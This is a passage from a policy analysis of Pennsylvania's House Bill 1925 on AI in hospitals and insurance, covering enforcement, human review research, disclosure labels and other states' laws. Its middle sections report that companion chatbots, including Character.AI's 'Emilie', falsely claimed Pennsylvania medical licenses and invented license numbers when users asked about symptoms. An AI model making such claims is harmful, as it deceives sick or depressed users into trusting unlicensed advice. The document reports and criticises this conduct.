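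The Department of Health would have a much harder job. It inspects hospitals and nursing homes, but it does not license ordinary doctors' and dentists' offices, which the bill would also require to file. If 2,000 dental offices filed statements and one official spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about two months, and the official would learn little because the attestations would be nearly identical. The detailed filings the introduced bill called for would have been more informative, but reading them would have taken far longer and required people who understand machine learning.

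Checking whether a statement is true would take even more work. To find out whether sepsis software misses more cases among some groups of patients, the department would need the hospital's data and someone able to analyze it. It could do this for a few hospitals each year, choosing some at random and others because of complaints. The bill allows such audits but does not require them.

With so few audits, even the maximum fine would be a weak deterrent. If the department examined one hospital in 50 each year, a hospital that constantly broke the rules would pay an average of at most $5,000 a year in departmental fines. Carefully reviewing a single AI system every quarter could easily cost more than that in staff time.

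## Would the bill stop a chatbot from claiming to be a doctor?

House Bill 1925 would not stop the chatbots that have recently claimed to be Pennsylvania doctors. The bill regulates health care facilities, insurers and Medicaid plans, while those chatbots belong to companies that offer companionship and role-play directly to the public. The state is trying to stop one of these companies with a much older law on medical licensing, which may or may not apply to software.

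### Why people connected the bill to chatbots

The House committee approved the bill on the day the Shapiro administration announced its lawsuit against Character.AI, and KYW Newsradio began its report on the vote with the lawsuit. Venkat, the bill's sponsor, also made the connection, telling the Pittsburgh station WPXI in *Allegheny County representative pushing for law to rein in AI* that "AI is running amok, representing itself as a licensed medical professional," and that this is illegal in Pennsylvania. But Venkat then described narrower aims, which were to tell patients about AI in their care and to require a human decision-maker for critical decisions.

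The committee's text does not forbid AI from claiming to hold a license. The only technology vendors it mentions are those that offer products for use by a facility, insurer or plan. A company that serves only consumers has no duties under the bill.

The House's September floor amendment probably did not add a rule for companion chatbots. The bill's title still covers only facilities, insurers and managed care plans. Pennsylvania's constitution requires a title to express a bill's subject clearly, so a chatbot rule would have fit poorly under this one. Chestnut Hill Local's partial list of the passed bill's provisions also includes no such rule.

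Even if the state proved that Character.AI practices medicine, the company's website probably would not count as a "health care setting," and therefore a facility, because the bill's examples are all conventional places of care. Treating it as a facility would also oddly require the company to disclose its AI and file a yearly compliance statement for conduct that the state wants it to stop.

The bill would do more about a chatbot on a hospital's own website. If the chatbot discussed a patient's test results, the bill would require a label saying that AI generated the messages, which would contradict any claim to be a doctor. But the bill would not forbid the claim, and a chatbot that answered general questions from someone who had never visited the hospital might not need a label.

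### What the state alleges about "Emilie"

Character Technologies, a California company, runs Character.AI, where people talk with AI characters that users have designed. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) puts its audience at more than 20 million people a month and its characters at more than 18 million. The basic service is free.

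An investigator for the department, which oversees professional licensing, opened an account in Harrisburg and searched for "psychiatry". The many results included Emilie, a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with her about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026.

The investigator reported feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked about booking an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication would help, Emilie replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." The character claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered with Britain's medical regulator. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a license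 number, PS306189, which is not a valid medical license number in the state.

Emilie claimed the Pennsylvania license only after the investigator asked about it. But a cautious patient would ask the same question, so a false answer is most likely to mislead the people who try to check for a license.

The State Board of Medicine, part of the department, sued in Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. It relies on the Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful for "any person" to practice medicine, or offer to, without a license. The board does not have to show that the conduct injured anyone, so one conversation with an investigator could be enough, even though the investigator knew Emilie was software.

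The Shapiro Administration says the state wants a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply while the case continues. Health Law Advisor, a law firm's blog, quotes the petition's request that the court order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine". It is unclear from that wording whether the company must remove every doctor character or only prevent the characters from claiming real licenses.

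The suit was the first from a task force of 12 Department of State employees, which began work in February. The department also opened a hotline and an online form for complaints about chatbots. *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026) reported that the department had received 18 complaints by May. That is few compared with the 45,500 interactions with Emilie alone. It may mean that most users know they are talking to a fictional character, but a user who believed the character would also have no reason to complain.

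### The company's defense

Character Technologies told NBC News in a statement, quoted by WPXI, that users create the characters for entertainment and role-play. The company said every chat carries prominent disclaimers warning that the characters are invented and that users should treat what the characters say as fiction.

The disclaimers help the company, because users who have just seen one have less reason to believe Emilie is licensed. But the character's answers contradict the disclaimers. A user who doubts Emilie and asks about its credentials during a conversation about depression gets a detailed assurance that includes a license number. A general warning on the same screen may not outweigh that assurance.

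A spokesperson declined to discuss the lawsuit itself with White, so the company may raise other defenses in court. News accounts from May and June mention no ruling. It is unclear whether the court acted on the preliminary injunction later in 2026.

### Spotlight PA's test

Other services have the same problem as Character.AI. The news organization Spotlight PA repeated the state's experiment on other services, and White (2026) published the results in June in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*. White used online articles and message boards to find 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose an existing doctor character or, where necessary, created one by writing a description, then gave it a list of invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

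Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical license and gave a false number when the reporter asked for one. On Talkie, the reporter used an existing character called "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested that depression could explain the symptoms, asked about family history, claimed five years of practice and gave "12345" as its license number.

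When the reporter asked the chatbot on Replika if it was a doctor, it replied that it could not give advice and recommended seeing a health care provider. It gave a false license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

The Talkie result is more worrying than the Replika one because a person who finds Dr. Jenna on a list, unlike one who tells a chatbot to be a doctor, may not know where the claim came from. The test does not show how often these chatbots make such claims in ordinary use or how many people believe them.

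Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed professionals. This suggests that developers can prevent such claims, though this may be harder for a company whose product is meant to stay in character.

Replika responded that it "is not a medical triage service and has never offered itself as one". It also said it had taken measures to address "valid concerns" in the state's lawsuit, but did not describe the measures. Kindroid cited its terms of service, under which its products are for entertainment and do not offer medical advice. It said that a model playing a physician will make up a license number to suit the role, just as it would a patient's history, and cannot search the medical board's registry. The other three companies did not answer White's questions about safeguards.

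Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that disclaimers get through to users. Kraschnewski coauthored a study in which physicians judged about 76% of common language models' diagnoses to be accurate, and told White that the error rate was more than double an average physician's. The study did not test companion chatbots, and newer models may do better. But a person without a license may not practice medicine even if the advice is good, so better accuracy would not settle the licensing question.

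Kraschnewski also pointed out that when doctors use AI, they can use their medical training to judge its output before it affects a patient. House Bill 1925 is about that kind of use. Someone who consults Dr. Jenna at home has no professional to catch a mistake.

### Can a medical licensing law reach software?

Under Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes, a corporation is a "person" but software is not, so Character Technologies can violate the Medical Practice Act and its character Emilie cannot. The state therefore accuses the company of practicing medicine "by allowing" Emilie to talk with the public while posing as a doctor.

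The state still has to show that the character's words count as the company's conduct. The company runs the model that wrote them, and no human approved the reply, so no one else seems more responsible. But people who pretend to be doctors usually know they are doing it, and perhaps nobody at Character Technologies decided that Emilie should claim a Pennsylvania license or knew that it had. A court could still find that a business is responsible for what its product predictably does. That argument is stronger now that the lawsuit and Spotlight PA's test have put every company in this market on notice.

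The act prohibits falsely claiming to be authorized to practice medicine, as well as practicing it without authorization. The false claim is easier to prove because the court doesn't have to decide whether discussing symptoms and offering an assessment amount to practicing medicine. A broad ruling on that question could threaten general-purpose chatbots that answer health questions without pretending to be doctors, so the court has a good reason to decide the case on the false claim if it can.

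An actor who plays a surgeon on television does not need a medical license, even if the script includes a license number. But a television surgeon does not ask about a viewer's own symptoms or offer the viewer an assessment, as Emilie did with a user. This difference would weaken any reply from the company that a character in a story does not really claim anything.

Pennsylvania could also use its consumer protection law, which prohibits misrepresenting a person's status or approval. The attorney general could argue that falsely claiming a medical license is a deceptive practice, without proving that anyone practiced medicine. The company's disclaimers would matter just as much in that case, because the main issue would be whether the chatbot was likely to mislead users. Kentucky sued the same company in January 2026 under its consumer protection and privacy laws, mostly over dangers to children.

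### Free speech

Character Technologies could also argue that the First Amendment protects its characters' words, as it did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In that case, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots, and his mother sued the company in federal court in Florida. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, describes the central question as whether chatbots have some of the same free speech rights as people.

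The judge let the case continue in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, calls her analysis of the issue cursory. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind Pennsylvania's courts. The two sides have since agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

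Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the state could still restrict some of it because the Constitution does not protect all speech, as law professor Mary Anne Franks notes in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. False statements are a difficult category. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, but the lead opinion distinguished those lies from fraud and from false claims made to gain money or other benefits. A fake medical license that persuades a sick person to trust bad advice is much closer to fraud than to an idle boast, unless the person understands that the license is part of a story.

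If the court's order only barred chatbots from claiming a real Pennsylvania license, writers and players would lose very little, because they can enjoy a hospital drama without a license number. An order against all doctor characters would restrict a lot of harmless fiction and be harder to defend.

### Platform immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It can block civil lawsuits by states as well as by private parties. According to the law firm Dechert, a user created Emilie, so Character Technologies could argue that it only hosted a character that someone else made.

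The immunity does not cover information that the company helped to create. A user may have written Emilie's name and description, but the company's model composed the answers to the investigator. In its petition, the state emphasizes that users create the characters, which supports the company's argument, but also explains that a language model generates new text in response to a prompt, which supports the state's.

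Kindroid told Spotlight PA that the model generates fake license numbers to suit the role, which would make it hard for the company to blame its users for them. Kindroid would have a stronger claim to immunity if a user had written a fake license number into the character's description and the chatbot had repeated it. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to text that a model generates, so the state could win on the licensing law and still lose the case on immunity.

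### Pennsylvania's chatbot bills

Pennsylvania lawmakers also considered bills that address chatbots directly. One, sponsored by Sen. Tracy Pennycuick, a Montgomery County Republican, passed the Senate in March 2026. It would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person and to refer users who mention self-harm to a crisis service, with stricter rules for conversations with minors. A House committee had not voted on the bill by June.

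The House passed its own bill on companion chatbots for children on 28 September, two days before it passed House Bill 1925. Rep. Melissa Shusterman, a Chester County Democrat, sponsored the bill, which passed 133-70 with the votes of all 103 Democrats and 30 Republicans. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette reported that it sets safety protocols and disclosure rules for companies that operate these chatbots. The attorney general would enforce them, with fines of up to $100,000 a day for each violation. Three days of fines for a single violation could exceed the most a department could fine a hospital in a year under House Bill 1925.

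Rep. Ortitay, who supported House Bill 1925, objected that the chatbot bill would make companies "collect more information on everyone", because they would have to know each user's age. Companies would then have a record of which users were children. Ortitay called the bill "an important start" but wanted lawmakers to get it right before it became law.

In February, Gov. Shapiro asked for four measures: age verification with parental consent, detection of threats of self-harm or violence by children, periodic reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and a ban on sexual or violent content featuring children. The four do not include a ban on claiming a professional license, and the news accounts of the two bills do not mention one. Any chatbot bill that had not passed both chambers by 30 November expired along with House Bill 1925.

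The reminders would help somewhat, since a user who remembers that Emilie is software should realize it cannot hold a medical license. But Character.AI says it already shows a similar warning in every chat, and the state sued anyway. If lawmakers limited the reminders to children, the law would also do little for adults, who ask chatbots about their health too.

Another recent law comes closer to addressing the problem. In 2025 Shapiro signed a Pennycuick bill that made it a crime to use AI to create a person's "digital likeness" without consent in order to defraud or injure someone. This could apply to a scammer who copied a real doctor's face or voice, but not to an invented psychiatrist.

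The legislature could instead prohibit companies from offering a chatbot that claims to hold a professional license, as a few other states have done in various forms. The state would then not have to prove that a chatbot practiced medicine, though companies could still raise free speech and Section 230 defenses. The rule would fit better in the licensing laws than in House Bill 1925, because the Department of State and its boards already pursue people who pose as professionals. It should also cover professions other than medicine. The Medical Practice Act allowed the state to act against a false psychiatrist, but psychologists, nurses and social workers have separate licensing laws, and a lonely or depressed user might trust a chatbot that claimed to be one of them just as much.

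## Do disclosure and human review protect patients?

House Bill 1925 is based on the assumptions that patients benefit from knowing when a hospital or insurer uses AI, and that AI is safer when a person makes the decision. At the December 2025 hearing, Venkat said that the best outcomes come from a human working with AI rather than from AI alone.

Research from 2025 and 2026 only partly supports the idea that disclosure and human review protect patients. Doctors usually do better with AI than without it, but on written cases AI alone often does better than doctors using it, and doctors accept many of its mistakes. The case for human review is stronger in insurance, because the bill requires it only before a decision against the patient. Disclosure can change how patients feel about a message, but it protects them only if they can act on the disclosure.

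### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the closest tests of Venkat's claim, added to the paper in 2026. The researchers recruited 101 American physicians, mostly in internal medicine, family medicine and emergency medicine, and had each write treatment plans for six cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For two cases the physicians could use only ordinary references, for two they also had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers scored the plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions. Plans lost credit for harmful recommendations and for leaving out something the patient needed.

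The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they barely used it. Only 72 of the 101 sent any messages to the AI that the study provided, and those 72 averaged 1.8 messages per case. They also left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all of its suggestions, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI. Doctors and AI evidently make different mistakes, so Venkat is right about what the combination could achieve, although the physicians in this study did not achieve it.

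The scoring may exaggerate the AI's lead because it rewards complete written plans, and doctors might not write down advice they would give in person. The researchers also added missing details to some cases. In a clinic, somebody has to find those details by examining the patient. Writing a better plan from a good summary doesn't show that an AI could replace the person who wrote the summary.

The AI was not safe by itself either. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Omissions are hard for a human reviewer to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing from an answer that otherwise looks sensible. Even the worst system was better than no advice, though, since doing nothing for any patient would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

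An earlier trial also found a gap between assisted doctors and AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with and without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Comparing the two trials suggests that doctors now benefit more from AI than they did in 2024, but the AI has also improved.

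Radiologists have shown the same reluctance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet giving them its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment, proposes instead that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest.

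Other researchers are more optimistic about clinicians and AI working together. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that teams can outperform either partner alone because AI recognizes patterns at scale while clinicians understand the whole patient. It cites a study in which radiologists who started from AI-drafted reports worked faster and detected more, with no loss of overall quality. These gains do not show that the radiologists outperformed the software alone. A meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

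### What happened to real patients

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, but a trial in Kenya measured what happened to patients. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during the visit but leaves every decision to the clinician. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.

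*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, but independent physicians judged the errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

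*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial with 103 of Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. But the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not show that the AI helped. Because few treatments failed in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

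Clinicians' notes improved when they had the AI, and experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. A better plan may not change the outcome if the patient would have recovered anyway, as most people with minor infections do.

The researchers also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but the clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it completely in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases. The clinicians seem to have disregarded potentially helpful advice more often than they accepted advice uncritically.

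For ethical reasons, no group in the trial received care from AI alone, so the trial could not test whether the human made the AI safer. The system caused no detectable harm with a human in charge. Pennsylvania's doctors have more training than Kenya's clinical officers and might use the alerts better or need them less.

### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

Human review is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, so in the most relevant experiments, researchers deliberately give doctors bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers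 had planted errors in three of the six cases.

The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the entire difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points on each of those. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants did so.

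This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The trial shows that a short course is not enough protection. It had no group working without AI, so it could not test whether flawed AI is worse than none.

Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested ratings for a set of mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the results do not predict how often a real product that is usually right would mislead doctors.

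*From model failure to system harm* summarizes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians the AI's reasons, by highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced it, did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

Citations can even make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. Some of the gain may have come from thinking again, since the study had no group that took a second look without AI. The counts in the paper imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the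 physicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

In 48 decisions, however, the physician began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, though the difference is very large. The physicians who gave up a correct answer had opened the evidence and judged it, so a rule requiring them to look at the evidence would not prevent this error.

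An insurer's software could easily have the same effect. A recommendation to deny an MRI for back pain might accurately quote the insurer's physical therapy rule, and a reviewer who checked the rule but not the therapist's notes might feel that the evidence was conclusive.

### Why review before a denial is different

These results might be a reason for Pennsylvania to let good AI make more decisions by itself. That argument is serious in medicine, where a doctor can wrongly override a correct recommendation, but it is much weaker for insurance denials.

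The bill's insurance rule applies only to decisions against the patient, so it gives reviewers no chance to turn an approval into a denial. If the software recommends a denial, the reviewer can either agree or approve the care, so even a mediocre reviewer will prevent some wrong denials. For example, if software wrongly recommended denying 100 requests and reviewers caught 35 of the mistakes, 65 would be wrongly denied instead of 100.

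Reviewers would also approve some care that the software had correctly recommended denying, but those mistakes usually do less harm than wrong denials.

The benefit could shrink if insurers let their software recommend denials more freely because they expected reviewers to catch the bad ones. The order of the work is also a concern, because Liu and colleagues found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other. An insurer whose software sorts requests and passes the doubtful ones to a doctor is using something close to a handoff.

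### How much time does a reviewer need?

A reviewer can't catch errors in a case without spending time on it. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors issued 300,000 denials over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours. Spending five minutes reading each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Five minutes is only an illustration, and a simple coding mismatch might take less. But the comparison shows why an insurer might resist a rule that requires reading the records, and why such a rule could change outcomes.

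Managers can also limit a reviewer's judgment. STAT reported that UnitedHealth's managers held employees to the algorithm's projections. If so, the employees had little room to depart from them, however long they spent on a case. Neither company's alleged practices show what is normal for insurers.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI is hard to interpret. A reviewer who overrules it in 1% of cases might be careless, or the AI might be right 99% of the time. An insurer could find out by borrowing the Pakistani trial's method and planting recommendations it knows are wrong among the real ones. It would count how many the reviewers catch and correct the test cases before any patient receives a decision. The bill does not require this, but it would test human review much better than a signature does.

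### What successful appeals show

Appeals provide another check on denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. House Bill 1925 would not have covered Medicare Advantage plans, but they offer extensive data on how insurers handle prior authorization.

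The 80.7% figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it does not mean that 80.7% of all denials were wrong. The insurers denied about four million requests, or 7.7% of the total, and patients appealed only 11.5% of those denials. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 115 and the insurers reversed about 93 of them, while the 885 that patients did not appeal were not reviewed again.

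If every denial reversed on appeal was wrong and every denial upheld was right, the overall error rate depends on the 885 denials that were not appealed. It would be about 9% if all of those were right, about 54% if half were wrong, and about 98% if all were wrong. The appeals data are not enough to determine which figure is closest to the truth. Using 80.7% as the error rate requires assuming that people who did not appeal had cases just as good as those of people who did.

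Appealed cases are probably stronger than average, because doctors have a reason to appeal the denials they expect to overturn. But some patients with excellent cases never appeal because they are too ill, do not know that they can, or pay for the care themselves, so some of the unappealed denials were probably wrong too.

A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the first reviewer's decision was unreasonable, because the patient may have won after the doctor sent records that were missing the first time. Some reversals are only partial. An insurer can also uphold a denial that an outside doctor would consider wrong.

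To learn the real error rate, a regulator would have to take a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and have independent clinicians review the full records. The bill's rules on documentation and record-keeping would make this easier. The Insurance Department could also compare denials that followed an AI recommendation with those that did not. The Medicare Advantage figures combine the two, so they cannot show whether AI makes wrong denials more common.

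They do show that a second review often leads to a different answer. Federal rules already require a suitable professional to review these denials before the insurer issues them, yet the insurers themselves reversed most of those patients appealed. Many denials are evidently worth reviewing again even after human review.

### What an AI label does for patients

Disclosure is meant to let patients know how a hospital or insurer treats them, even if the AI works well. Rep. Ortitay told the House that trust comes from knowing "there is still a real person on the other end," according to Chestnut Hill Local.

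*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Duke University that tested a version of that idea by asking 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. Respondents preferred AI-written replies to human-written ones by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But they were less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply than when told that a human had. More than 75% were satisfied in every case.

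Ortitay therefore seems to be right that patients value a human author, though they may prefer the AI's writing when they do not know its source. Patient satisfaction is a poor way to judge disclosure, because the label lowers satisfaction even when the advice is the same. By reducing trust, the label might lead some patients to ignore good advice and others to call the clinic about bad advice and avoid a mistake. Satisfaction surveys do not measure which happens more often.

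There is still a good reason to require the label, which is that hospitals should not keep patients satisfied by letting them believe a doctor wrote something no doctor has seen. The bill's instructions for reaching a human provider also give patients a way to act on the disclosure, which makes it more useful than a statement that only says AI wrote the message.

The Duke result gives hospitals a reason to use the bill's exception for messages that a provider has read, reviewed and approved. Patients would see no label and might be more satisfied, and they would also be safer if the provider reads carefully. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. So if a clinic's staff approve almost every draft without changes, they may have stopped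 reading. The AI may instead have improved since those pilots, and the clinic could find out by having another clinician reread a sample of the approved messages.

General notices are less promising. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of American physicians said they used AI. If most clinics use AI in clinical decisions, most will post similar notices, which will not help patients tell which clinics use it well. A patient who reads the notice can do little more than ask the doctor about it, which might lead to a useful conversation, or go to another clinic, which probably uses AI too.

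The notice may do more good indirectly. Reporters, patient groups and researchers could compare what hospitals disclose, and a hospital that has to announce its use of AI has a reason to make sure it can defend that use. These benefits would be greater if the notices named the products.

### Which failures would the bill catch?

The bill requires a documented review, which directly addresses the worst practice, denying care without opening the patient's file. This requirement does much less to prevent a reviewer from opening the file and then agreeing with the AI too readily. The bill's committee text requires judgment "independent of any recommendations" by AI, but it lets the reviewer see the recommendation first.

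An insurer could hide the software's recommendation until the reviewer had recorded a decision. This would not eliminate automation bias, since the physicians in Chanda's study recorded their own answers first and often gave up correct ones. But it would leave a record, so the Insurance Department could ask why a reviewer switched from approval to denial after seeing the recommendation. The department could encourage this practice through guidance, at least for expensive or urgent care.

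Protection from penalties matters if managers pressure employees to match an algorithm's projection. But it helps only doctors who notice that something is wrong. Many physicians in these experiments followed the AI's mistakes even though nobody had threatened to punish them for disagreeing with it.

The same protection could also cover doctors who use bad judgment. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often ignored alerts that experts considered sound. A Pennsylvania hospital that found a doctor doing this could offer training, but would need other evidence of poor care before penalizing the doctor. The protection still seems worth having, because an employer can easily misuse the power to punish disagreement, but the legislature should not assume that a doctor who overrules the AI is usually right.

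Quarterly checks may be the most valuable of the three safeguards. If people often accept an AI's mistakes, the surest way to protect patients is to reduce those mistakes. The checks must also cover how staff use the AI and what happens to patients, so a hospital could count how often clinicians reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice. The hospital would need to judge some cases independently to tell good advice from bad. Measuring only the software's average accuracy would satisfy a lenient regulator but would not show how often clinicians make either error.

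These checks are also the best chance of finding biased AI, because the 457 clinicians in the study did not reliably correct for it. But the checks could still miss a bias that affects a small group of patients, since it may hardly change the average.

The bill does not address the reviewer's working conditions. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that, for oversight to be meaningful, a clinician must not only be present but also have the knowledge to judge the output, the attention to think about it, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene. House Bill 1925 protects the clinician's authority to decide, but it does not limit how many cases a reviewer handles in an hour or require that the reviewer know anything about the software.

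The bill may also not cover AI that doctors choose for themselves. Its duties apply when a facility uses AI, but many of the tools now in use are sold or given directly to physicians. If an employed doctor consults a chatbot on a personal phone, the hospital may not know, so it couldn't tell patients or review the chatbot every quarter. A hospital could address this in its written AI policies by approving certain tools and banning others, though a ban would be hard to enforce.

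A second AI could also serve as a safeguard, though the bill does not mention this. Wu and colleagues found that having one model check another's advice could reduce harmful errors, especially when the models came from different companies and the stronger one produced the final advice. Some combinations did no better than a single model. Such a check would not count as human review under the bill, and it should not, because a patient denied care deserves a person who can answer for the decision. But a hospital could use it to look for omissions, which are the errors people find hardest to see, before the doctor reads the advice.

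## How does the bill compare with other states' laws?

Much of House Bill 1925 closely follows two laws that California passed in 2024. Senate Bill (SB) 1120 regulates software that health insurers use in utilization review, and Assembly Bill (AB) 3030 requires labels on AI-written messages to patients. Pennsylvania's sponsors borrowed many phrases from these laws, combined the two subjects in one bill and added other duties. Other states' laws cover subjects that the Pennsylvania bill does not, such as AI therapists and note-taking software.

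### How many states have health AI laws?

The comparison depends on what counts as a health AI law. Manatt Health, a law firm's health practice, counts 33 laws enacted by 22 states in 2026, out of more than 280 bills, in its *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). The count runs to the end of July, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), so it excludes the laws California's governor signed in September. It includes laws on chatbots and on state agencies' own use of AI, which are outside House Bill 1925's subject.

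The count also covers only one year's new laws. Manatt Health's *Q2 AI Policies* (2025) counted 27 laws in 17 states for the 2025 sessions. Some states are in both the 17 and the 22, so adding the two numbers does not give the number of states that now have at least one such law.

Fewer states regulate AI in coverage decisions. Nine had a statute on this as of April, according to Digital Health Insights (2026), which cites the health policy organization KFF. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that set new rules during 2026, and some of these states may be among the nine. At least 25 states have issued guidance based on the insurance commissioners' model bulletin, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Pennsylvania has issued this guidance but has no statute on AI in coverage decisions.

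### Seven laws side by side

The table compares the committee's text of House Bill 1925 with six enacted laws. The years show when each law takes effect.

| Law | Who is bound | What triggers it | Must a human decide? | What patients are told | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania HB 1925 (not enacted) | Care facilities, private insurers, Medicaid and CHIP plans | AI in clinical decisions or utilization review | Yes, before a coverage denial; AI may not supersede a clinician's decision | That AI is in use; labels on some AI-written messages | Three departments and the attorney general |
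| California SB 1120 (2025) | Health insurers and health plans | Software in reviews of medical necessity | Yes, to deny, delay or modify care | No direct notice; insurers' written policies cover it | Two state insurance regulators |
| California AB 3030 (2025) | Health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices | Generative AI produces a message about clinical information | No | That AI generated it, and how to reach a person | Health department and medical boards |
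| California AB 489 (2026) | Companies that develop or deploy AI | AI or its advertising implies a health care license | No | No notice required | Licensing boards |
| California AB 1979 (2027) | Health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices | AI informs care or performs a clinical function | Yes, where the law requires a license | No notice required | Licensing boards |
| Illinois therapy law (2025) | Therapists and anyone who offers therapy | AI in therapy | Yes | Purpose of AI used with recorded sessions; consent required | State licensing department |
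| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | Health care practitioners | AI in diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Practitioner must review AI-created records | That the practitioner uses AI | Attorney general and licensing agencies |

### Insurers: California's model and Pennsylvania's changes

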